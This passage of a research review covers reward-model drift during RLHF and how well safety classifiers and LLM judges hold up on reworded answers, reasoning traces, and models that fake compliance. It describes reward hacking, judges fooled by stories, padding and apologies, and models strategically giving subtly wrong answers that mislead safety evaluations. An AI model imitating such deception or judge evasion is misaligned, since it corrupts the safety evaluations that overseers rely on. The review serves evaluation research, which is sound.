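The proposed method, D2PO, keeps updating the reward model as the policy trains. It started with 1,600 human comparisons and collected another 1,000 to 4,000 during training, usually for pairs of answers that the reward model scored most closely. Between these collections, the reward model labelled many more pairs for the policy to train on. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, with about a tenth as many comparisons as the frozen model had. Which answers people had compared therefore mattered more than how many for keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changed.

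Singhal and colleagues also tested a realistic setting, training a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a strong existing reward model supplying the true rewards. The refreshed reward model was more accurate than the frozen one earlier in training, but by less than on the simpler tasks. A separate chat benchmark showed no consistent benefit. The collapse to 50% came from very small policies, of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on artificial tasks, so it is a poor guide to how far a modern reward model's accuracy would fall.

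### Reweighting old comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to update the reward model without new labels, which are expensive.

They begin by showing why a reward model can go wrong even with unlimited data. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons of the starting policy's answers, and Lᵢ(θ) its average loss on comparisons of the answers of a later policy i. Standard training looks for the parameters θ° that minimize L₁. But policy i needs the parameters θ* that minimize Lᵢ, and by definition

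Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

The two sets of parameters differ because a real reward model cannot match human preferences exactly, so the parameters that fit best depend on which answers are common. More comparisons from the starting policy only bring the learned parameters closer to θ°. The policy then trains on the wrong reward and may never reach the best behaviour.

The correction gives each old comparison a weight:

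w = [πᵢ(a⁺ | s) × πᵢ(a⁻ | s)] / [π₁(a⁺ | s) × π₁(a⁻ | s)]

Here, s is the prompt, a⁺ is the answer people preferred, and a⁻ is the one they rejected. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two answers, the comparison gets a weight of four. The probability that a person prefers a⁺ does not depend on which policy wrote the answers, so it cancels out of the ratio. Averaging the weighted loss over the old comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of Lᵢ.

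Reweighting cannot supply judgments on kinds of answer that nobody has compared. It is still mathematically valid, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. But the bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it is weakest when the policy has moved furthest.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the results matched the theory. The original reward model lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward began to fall. Two rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible one. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model rated above reference answers.

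| Task | Policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summarization and small for chat, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the weights. Extreme weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into about 1.01, so the comparisons end up almost equally weighted. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the starting one. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached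 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the new penalty. Each figure in that test is from a single run.

### Updating the reward model and the policy together

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats joint updating as a family of methods. One of them, APO, is a game in which the reward model and the policy take turns improving against each other, without new human labels at every step. The survey concludes that these methods reduce the distribution shift, a stronger claim than D2PO's chat results support. It also reports that another method, URPO, often failed to produce a reliable evaluator when the model generated all of its own reward signals, and still needed external human preference data.

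Singhal and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they used the policy as its own reward model. Training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on a third, though it gave the best result on the fourth. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels contaminated its judgment. Anthropic and Meta avoided this problem by collecting new human comparisons about once a week.

The problem also occurs in video generation. *CoRe* (2026) found that a generator learned to exploit a fixed reward model, and proposed continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

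### A high benchmark score may not carry over to a different policy

Some reward models suit a policy badly from the start. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, for most of which the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. They then checked whether a reward model's score predicts how useful it is in practice.

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it chooses answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in a set of standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the accuracy of its chosen answers was 0.87.

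The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 different reward models. The ones that suited the policy improved it by similar amounts, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But reward models built from a different base model than the policy's often failed to improve it, even when they had top scores. Performance also dropped sharply when a reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

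The amount of optimization may explain part of the contrast, though the experiment did not test this. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats and never changes the policy, so the reward model scores only the starting policy's answers. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point, where a reward model with a different origin may have different weak spots. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

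### Errors that do not hurt training

A fall in accuracy does not always mean worse training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what happens to a policy when the reward model scores particular answers wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, the rate at which training favours an answer y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) is its score. Several results follow from this expression. Suppose a reward model gives a poor answer a score that is too high but still below average. Training will push the answer down anyway, so the error does little harm. An error on a very improbable answer also has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero.

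Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and all others have a reward of −1. Training on the true rewards favours the mediocre answer first because it is much more probable, and the policy can get stuck there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one.

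A reward model can still go stale despite the result about improbable answers, because the initial probability below which errors are sure to stay harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A long run can therefore make an overrated answer common even if it was rare at first. The proofs also cover only a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

Shang and colleagues used the theory to design an accuracy measure that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measure with how much the language models improved. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So accuracy figures like those in D2PO show that a reward model is failing, but they don't reliably predict how much worse the policy will be as a result.

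### Confidence under shift, and a reward that stayed calibrated

LeVine and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models are overconfident on mildly unfamiliar answers. A policy that changes gradually will produce such answers first, so the reward model's confidence is least likely to reveal the shift when it begins.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a frozen evaluator that held up much better. They adapted a language model with about 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a mathematics answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They calibrated it by fitting two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it. They used its probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B and checked them against the answer key throughout training.

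Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the evaluator had an AUROC of 0.956 on the policy's own answers and an expected calibration error of 7.4%. An ordinary LLM judge based on the same model had an AUROC of 0.943 and a calibration error of 14.1%. The evaluator's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign of the widening gap that overoptimization produces. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random.

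This is good evidence that a frozen reward model need not lose accuracy quickly, but the conditions were favourable. The run was short, and the evaluator was about 15 times larger than the policy. Mathematics answers are also either right or wrong, which gives the policy less room to exploit the evaluator than judgments of helpfulness or harm would. The study used a single run per reward, and its authors work for the company that built the evaluator.

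A second experiment used only problems that the policy usually failed. The evaluator still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. Wrong answers did not become more likely to pass as training went on, so the overconfidence came from the harder problems rather than from the policy learning to exploit the evaluator. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the calibration data, which covered problems of mixed difficulty, and suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. The policy still improved, though it seemed to learn less than it did from the answer key.

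## Safety classifiers faced with unfamiliar writing styles and reasoning traces

A safety classifier can lose accuracy when a new generator writes in a way that was rare in the classifier's training data. This can happen even when the classifier only labels outputs and plays no part in training the generator, so that nothing pushes the generator towards the classifier's mistakes. Tone, layout and length can change while the content stays just as harmful. Reasoning models also write long reasoning traces, which were absent from the training data of many classifiers.

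### The same content in a different style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of answers while keeping their content. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases.

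They then ran four classifiers on every version: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers each one missed.

| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
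| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

There were only 50 harmful answers, so a difference of 2 percentage points is a single answer. Stories had a much larger effect on the HarmBench classifier, which missed 12 more harmful answers. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms. ShieldGemma and WildGuard changed in the same way, so the story style seems to have made all three more likely to pass any answer, harmful or not. A lower threshold for stories might recover some of the loss, but a developer would first have to notice that the style had changed.

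Changes in writing style had little effect on Llama Guard 3. No style made it miss more harmful answers, and its false alarm rate on answers written as stories rose from 12% to 18%, a difference of three answers.

Generators also differ in how often they apologise. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much apologies affect 11 LLM judges that compare two answers for safety. The shift of up to 98% that others have quoted from their work comes from pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time.

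Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's second test was closer to normal use. The judges compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate changed by at most 15 points, and by 10 points or more for five of the 11 judges. An apology therefore matters most when the answers differ little in other ways. Even so, 15 points is enough to make one model look clearly safer than another when they differ only in politeness. One judge, Command R, instead marked apologetic answers down.

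The order of the two answers had an even larger effect in this test, up to 29 points. Developers can largely cancel that bias by running each comparison in both orders, but the bias from apologies has no equally simple fix.

The judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models agreed more often than smaller ones but were not consistently harder to sway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a judge could agree with human raters often and still be relying on apologies, because most of the safe answers in a test set may contain one.

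### Calibration by generator

Real generators differ in many features of style at once. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* compared nine guard models on answers from ten generators. The prompts included text designed to get around safety training, so some answers were unusual.

The first version of Llama Guard had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 10.5% on answers by Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers by another open model, Solar. The paper suggests that guard models vary more when their training answers came from a single source, and Llama Guard was trained on answers from Meta's Llama models. For four of the guard models, the table shows the lowest and highest results across the ten generators.

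| Guard model | Source of training answers | F1 (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama models | 44.4–74.6 | 10.5–49.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | Mistral | 33.3–83.3 | 17.4–36.3 |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0–94.5 | 9.2–37.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0–100 | 3.0–30.1 |

The F1 scores fit this explanation, though the HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the test answers came from the HarmBench project. The calibration errors fit it less well. WildGuard's error varied by 28 points across generators, compared with 19 points for Aegis-Guard, which was trained on one model's answers.

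The individual figures are also rough. There were only 45 answers from Solar and 69 from Llama 2, divided among up to 15 confidence bins, and bins with few answers tend to make the calibration error look larger than it is. Llama Guard was well calibrated on Llama 2's answers, but its F1 score on them was 44.4, its lowest. Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers, so the answers themselves are probably the reason. For example, a smaller share of them may have been harmful, which by itself lowers F1.

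Llama Guard 3 had similar calibration errors on the two generators, 27.4% on Llama 2 and 31.0% on Solar. It was better calibrated than the older version on Solar but considerably worse on Llama 2.

A further experiment suggests one reason why errors depend on the generator. The researchers replaced the answers with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these blanks an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt but only 16% after an unsafe one, so its ratings depended partly on the prompt. Such a classifier will do well on a generator that complies with most harmful requests, but will raise many false alarms on one that handles the same requests safely.

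Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a classifier's confidence scores with one number, only reduced the first Llama Guard's average error across the ten generators from 31.7% to 29.0%. The scaling number came from a separate set of prompts. A single correction is unlikely to suit every generator when the classifier's confidence is wrong by such different amounts.

### Harm inside reasoning traces

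A reasoning trace can contain harmful detail even if the final answer is a refusal. This matters when users can read the trace, as many developers allow. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing safety classifiers detect harm in traces as well as they do in answers.

The test data consisted of 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces from four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. Three AI safety experts judged each text, and the majority decided its label. About half the texts were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores (in percent) for five of the six classifiers tested, on texts from three of the four models.

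| Classifier | Claude, answers | Claude, traces | Gemini, answers | Gemini, traces | Grok, answers | Grok, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 36.4 | 13.0 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 42.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 | 11.3 | 39.0 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 56.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 | 23.0 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 | 21.4 | 65.3 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 53.4 |

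Every classifier did worse on traces than on answers for every generator, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. The scores on answers were already poor. When half the texts are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% sensitivity, which gives an F1 of about 67. Only WildGuard on Grok's answers reached that level.

Llama Guard did not improve with every new version. On Grok's traces, its F1 score rose from 6.9 to 36.5 and then 44.4 over the first three versions, but fell to 29.3 in the fourth. Developers therefore can't assume that the latest version will handle unfamiliar text better than earlier ones.

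This test compares two kinds of text from the same generators, so it does not measure how a classifier's accuracy changes as newer models appear. It is still relevant to staleness because a developer who switches from an ordinary model to a reasoning model adds reasoning traces to the text the classifier has to judge. A newer benchmark, *TRACE* (2026), found a similar pattern in fourteen of the guard models it tested, which judged prompts best, final answers less well and reasoning traces worst.

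### Why traces are hard to judge

Safety classifiers struggle with reasoning traces partly because of their length. Most unsafe answers in two standard test sets have fewer than 500 tokens (word pieces), while unsafe traces can have more than 3,000. The harm may be in one step, surrounded by harmless text and followed by a safe conclusion.

To test this, Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into 100-token pieces and ran the classifiers on each piece, counting a trace as unsafe if any piece was flagged. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 50.7 to 76.7, and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3. The classifiers could evidently recognise much of the harm in short passages. But this rule also makes any classifier flag more traces, which may explain some of the gain, because flagging more tends to raise F1 when a classifier has been missing most of the harm.

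Eiras and colleagues found a similar effect when they added harmless text to ordinary answers. WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers when each had a harmless passage before and after it, up from one in the original test. The HarmBench classifier did well on that version, but it missed up to 94% of harmful answers as the harmless text at the end grew longer. The researchers designed these additions to fool the classifiers, so the figures do not show how often ordinary long text would fool them.

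Li and colleagues read Claude's traces and found that Claude often framed a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse. The classifiers seem to have scored low on these traces because they relied on the harmless framing. Length does not explain the low scores. The traces were fairly short, with a median of 182 tokens, and even among those of up to 128 tokens, the classifiers caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones.

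The definition of harm also contributed to the low scores. Li and colleagues use a middle category, "potentially harmful", for traces that give partial or conceptual information without the details needed to act on it. They counted these traces as unsafe when they compared classifiers. A classifier with a narrower definition would pass many of them, however well it handled reasoning traces.

### A classifier trained on traces

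Li and colleagues then trained their own small classifiers, also called ReasoningShield, on 7,000 traces from four open reasoning models. Three language models voted on the training labels, and people settled the cases with no majority. The larger classifier, with 3 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 91.8 on new traces from the same four generators and 81.4 on traces from the four commercial generators, which were absent from its training data.

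| Evaluator | Open generators | Commercial generators |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ReasoningShield instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o, ReasoningShield instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.8 | 42.2 |
| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |

Much of the 10.4-point fall seems to come from harder material, as with the mathematics judges. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which had the same instructions but no special training on either group's traces, lost 7.6 and 6.5 points. Unfamiliar generators may therefore account for only 3 or 4 points of the fall.

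The instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o gained 12 points on the open generators and 15 on the commercial ones when it used ReasoningShield's instructions instead of Llama Guard 3's. The new instructions include both ReasoningShield's definition of harm and a direction to go through the trace step by step, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. But Gemma 3 27B lost 8 points on the open generators and 23 on the commercial ones with the same change.

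A comparison with GuardReasoner shows more clearly what training on traces added. GuardReasoner is a family of classifiers that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Its 3-billion-parameter version has the same base model as ReasoningShield-3B and a similar training method, but it learned from ordinary prompts and answers. It had an average F1 of 80.0 on the traces, compared with 89.6 for ReasoningShield-3B. Training on traces probably accounts for less than the full 9.6-point difference, because ReasoningShield had also learned the test's definition of harm.

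### A study in which Llama Guard did well

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about Llama Guard. In February 2025, they gave 60 harmful requests to six reasoning models and labelled the 360 responses as safe, unsafe or unsure. They dropped the unsure cases and compared four evaluators with the human labels on the remaining 272.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 |
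|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Refusal string matching | 70.2% | 59.3% |

Refusal string matching is a simple program that searches for a list of stock refusal phrases. It probably did badly because a reasoning model can consider refusing in its trace and then comply, or refuse in words that are not on the list.

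Several differences help explain why Llama Guard did so much better in SafeChain than in ReasoningShield's test. One is that SafeChain treated the trace and the answer as a single response, so a classifier that missed harm in the trace could still find it in the answer. This would often have helped, because when Jiang and colleagues later had Llama Guard label the two parts separately, 61% of the unsafe traces on one set of prompts led to an unsafe answer, and 82% on another.

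SafeChain also left out the hardest cases, the 88 unsure responses that made up almost a quarter of the total, whereas Li and colleagues kept borderline traces and counted them as unsafe. The generators also differed. Five of SafeChain's six were open models, and in ReasoningShield's larger test, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 72.8 on traces from open models and 42.2 on traces from commercial ones.

The two results are therefore compatible. Llama Guard can be accurate on complete responses that people find easy to label and inaccurate on traces alone, especially borderline ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Llama Guard was robust enough to be their safety evaluator for reasoning models. That conclusion is reasonable for complete responses, but they also used Llama Guard to label traces separately, which their check had not covered. If it missed harm in the traces, as ReasoningShield's results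 suggest it might have, unsafe traces were more common than they reported.

### An audit in which judges did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 audit of safety judges, reports the worst results. The audit gave 100 HarmBench requests to four generators (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B), sending some as written and altering others with four attack methods. The altered prompts matter here mainly because they can produce garbled or oddly phrased answers.

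People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The authors rated 2,370 themselves, and the rest went to paid labellers. The authors reviewed 90 of the labellers' tasks and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. An output that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its content was wrong, which matters for generators that deliberately give false answers to harmful requests.

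The audit compared these labels with verdicts from Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. On 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, many accuracy figures were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The AUROC values of 0.48 to 0.64 mentioned earlier were for JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, so a different threshold would not have helped much there. Outputs from the smaller generators were slightly harder to judge.

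The main objection to the audit is that it covers only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so it leaves out most of the plain refusals. Suppose 90% of a generator's outputs are easy and 10% are hard, and a judge correctly labels 99% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 94.6%, but an audit of only the hard outputs would measure 55%.

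The selection also made the harmless outputs unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every one of them. Other judges with similar weaknesses would tend to make the same mistakes, which may be why one AUROC fell below 0.5. The audit also cannot measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. The figures are therefore not estimates of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

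They are more relevant to tests that count flagged outputs as successful attacks, because such tests depend on the flags being right. One attack method in the audit generated up to 10,000 outputs per request, and a standard test counts it as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags just 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 is above 99.9%. In one comparison, this method looked like the most successful before correction for false alarms and the least successful afterwards.

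It is unclear how often the flags were wrong, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are more likely to be right, since the paper also reports that the number of outputs fell as the harm rating rose from 1 to 5. If so, only about 22% of the labelled outputs were harmful, and StrongREJECT wrongly flagged the other 78%.

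*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that automatic judges performed better on another difficult sample. Two raters labelled 240 outputs, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. They considered 108 ambiguous or partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, Llama Guard matched the human label 102 times (77%) and GPT-4o 103 times (78%). The *Coin Flip* audit, by contrast, counted partial compliance as harmful and included such answers in its accuracy figures. Borderline answers may therefore explain much of its low accuracy, though the two samples also differ in other ways.

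### When judges agree and are wrong

If judges made independent mistakes, a developer could run several and trust the verdicts on which they agreed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a measure of agreement. Let p be the share of judges that flag an output. The agreement score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, S is 1 if they all give the same verdict, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly.

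The paper averaged this score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably mean high accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

A second test showed that the judges' mistakes overlapped strongly. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but on outputs that all the other judges got wrong, their accuracies fell to between 17% and 30%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, these accuracies would have stayed about the same. Agreement among judges therefore does not show that a verdict is right, though disagreement may still be a useful warning.

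The audit suggests testing generators only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest accuracy raised average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. This restriction also leaves out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

Combining judges can help when they have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three judges, including one that favoured the first answer in a pair and one that favoured the second. This panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, and it agreed with human raters nearly as well as the best single judge or better. But apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts. A vote cannot remove a bias that most of the judges share, and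 nine of the 11 judges in the study favoured the apologetic answer when the two were otherwise identical.

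## New model behaviours and changed definitions of harm

The classifiers that missed harm in stories and reasoning traces had suitable labels but applied them incorrectly, so examples in the new style could help. Labels can also become unsuitable, either because generators respond in ways the labels do not cover or because developers change what counts as harmful. In those cases, more examples of the old kind do not help.

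### Answers that sound harmful but are wrong

Most safety tests assume that a model will either refuse a harmful request or comply with it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) studies a third response, called strategic dishonesty, in which the model appears to comply but gives instructions that are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless.

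To see which models prefer fake compliance, Panfilov and colleagues gave harmful requests to more than 80 of them, with a system prompt stating that the model could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once. The prompt gave examples of three options: fake compliance, refusal and real compliance. Each model reasoned in writing, picked an option and then wrote its answer. Many leading models picked fake compliance, but rates differed widely even within one family. Grok-3 rarely picked it, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. The researchers found no explanation in the type of safety training, in reasoning or in a general tendency to lie. The prompt offered faking as an option, so these results do not show how often the models would do it unprompted.

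Fake answers are hard to detect because non-experts and weaker language models cannot tell, for example, whether a chemical formula would work. The researchers therefore wrote mathematics problems in two versions with the same underlying structure, one with a harmful theme and one with a harmless theme. A model that solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong is probably faking. Classifiers that use the models' internal activations also detected the dishonest answers.

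Judges that read only the text of an answer can mistake fake harm for real harm. In one test, researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws, removed any refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and StrongREJECT. The fakes misled all eight, and the judges rated fakes as real harm more often when a more capable model had written them. Llama Guard was misled least often, but only because it also misses a lot of real harm.

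More capable models were not clearly more inclined to fake. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and choosing dishonesty was 0.21, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). A frozen judge may therefore stay accurate on one new model and badly overstate the harm from the next, and a developer cannot predict which will happen from the new model's capability.

### How far judges overstate the harm

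Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured the error on 154 dishonest answers from the earlier study. They ran five existing or adapted methods and one of their own, SEAV, all built on Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran each method on 262 ordinary answers that people had labelled as successful or failed attacks.

| Method | Dishonest answers marked as successful attacks | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
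|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| LLM judge with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

StrongREJECT was the most accurate method on ordinary answers and the least accurate on dishonest ones. A developer who compared judges only on ordinary answers would have chosen it, and testing on more of those answers would have made the developer more confident in the choice.

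The fakes are difficult to judge partly because they are detailed. An automated check found specifics such as quantities, named compounds or ordered steps in 86% of the relevant dishonest answers but in only 45% of the ordinary ones.

SEAV splits an answer into steps, checks each one against web sources, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and rates whether someone could follow them. It needs about eight model calls and five searches per answer, which costs roughly $200 per 1,000 answers. SEAV still accepted 42% of the fakes. That figure fell to 18% with GLM-5 as the underlying model and a different search tool. When Wu and colleagues changed only the search tool, the rate barely changed, so most of the improvement came from the model.

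These percentages probably overstate the judges' error rates somewhat. The 154 answers were deliberately dishonest, but nobody checked each one for mistakes. Some may have contained working instructions by accident, and a judge would have been right to flag those.

The overstatement can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 100 attacks on an older model produce 20 sets of working instructions and 80 refusals, while 100 attacks on a newer model produce 5 sets of working instructions, 35 sets of fake instructions and 60 refusals. If a judge flags all the working sets and 80% of the fake ones, the measured success rate is 20% for the older model and 33% for the newer one, even though the newer model produced a quarter as many working sets.

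Accidental mistakes have the same effect. When Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to answers that four public datasets had labelled as successful attacks, it rejected 26 of 51, 17 of 49, 15 of 68 and none of 77. Nobody settled whether SEAV or the original labels were right where they disagreed.

Whether a flagged fake counts as an error depends on the purpose of the test. HarmBench counts an attempt to comply as a success for the attacker even if the content is wrong, as did the human labellers in the *Coin Flip* audit. For some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, the model should refuse outright, and Wu and colleagues accept that their method would understate the risk for such requests. A developer should count fakes when testing whether the model's refusals held up, but not when measuring how much usable help attackers received, so a single label cannot serve both purposes. Non-experts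 who relabel the data will also repeat the judge's mistake if they cannot tell which instructions work.

Fakes can also mislead automated attacks guided by a judge. Panfilov and colleagues ran one such attack against a model whose system prompt encouraged faking. The attack selected prompts that the HarmBench classifier counted as successes, but the activation classifiers rated 96% of the resulting answers as fake. Some researchers now train models to produce this effect. *Training with Honeypots* describes responses that automated judges often flag as harmful but that are of limited practical use. If developers adopt such methods, judges will have to evaluate more fakes, regardless of how models behave without such training.

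### Partial and redirected answers

OpenAI's switch from refusals to safe completions created a different problem for judges with only two labels, "refused" and "complied". Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about the wiring needed to set off fireworks from a distance. GPT-5 apologised and declined to give any figures, then listed the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for choosing a supplier.

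A judge that treats an opening apology as a refusal happens to be right about this answer, but it would miss dangerous figures that followed an apology. One that counts any useful help as compliance will wrongly flag the harmless checklist.

A judge trained to separate refusals from compliance can overestimate or underestimate harm when a model gives partial answers. Suppose a model gives 30 plain refusals, 60 partial answers that are safe, and 10 partial answers that include a detail the policy forbids. The true rate of harmful answers is 10%. A judge that flags everything except a plain refusal produces a rate of 70%, and one that flags only full compliance produces a rate of 0%. Training either judge on more answers labelled "refused" or "complied" would make its verdicts more consistent but would not bring its rate to 10%.

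OpenAI's own graders avoid the problem by asking two questions. One grader decides whether the answer breaks the content policy. Safe answers then get a helpfulness rating from 1 to 4:

- 1 for a plain refusal or an irrelevant answer
- 2 for general safety information
- 3 for partial help or concrete alternatives
- 4 for a full answer

Yuan and colleagues separately scored the safety and helpfulness of two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored more than a point higher on helpfulness. A judge that looked only for refusals could have mistaken that extra help for harm.

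Even a correct "unsafe" label doesn't show how harmful an answer is. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a separate grader rated the severity of the answers marked unsafe. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Two models with the same number of unsafe answers could therefore pose quite different risks.

Yuan and colleagues compared generators, not judges, so their results do not show how many safe completions an older judge would mislabel. The number could be large, because nearly half of the difficult outputs in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* were ambiguous or partly compliant.

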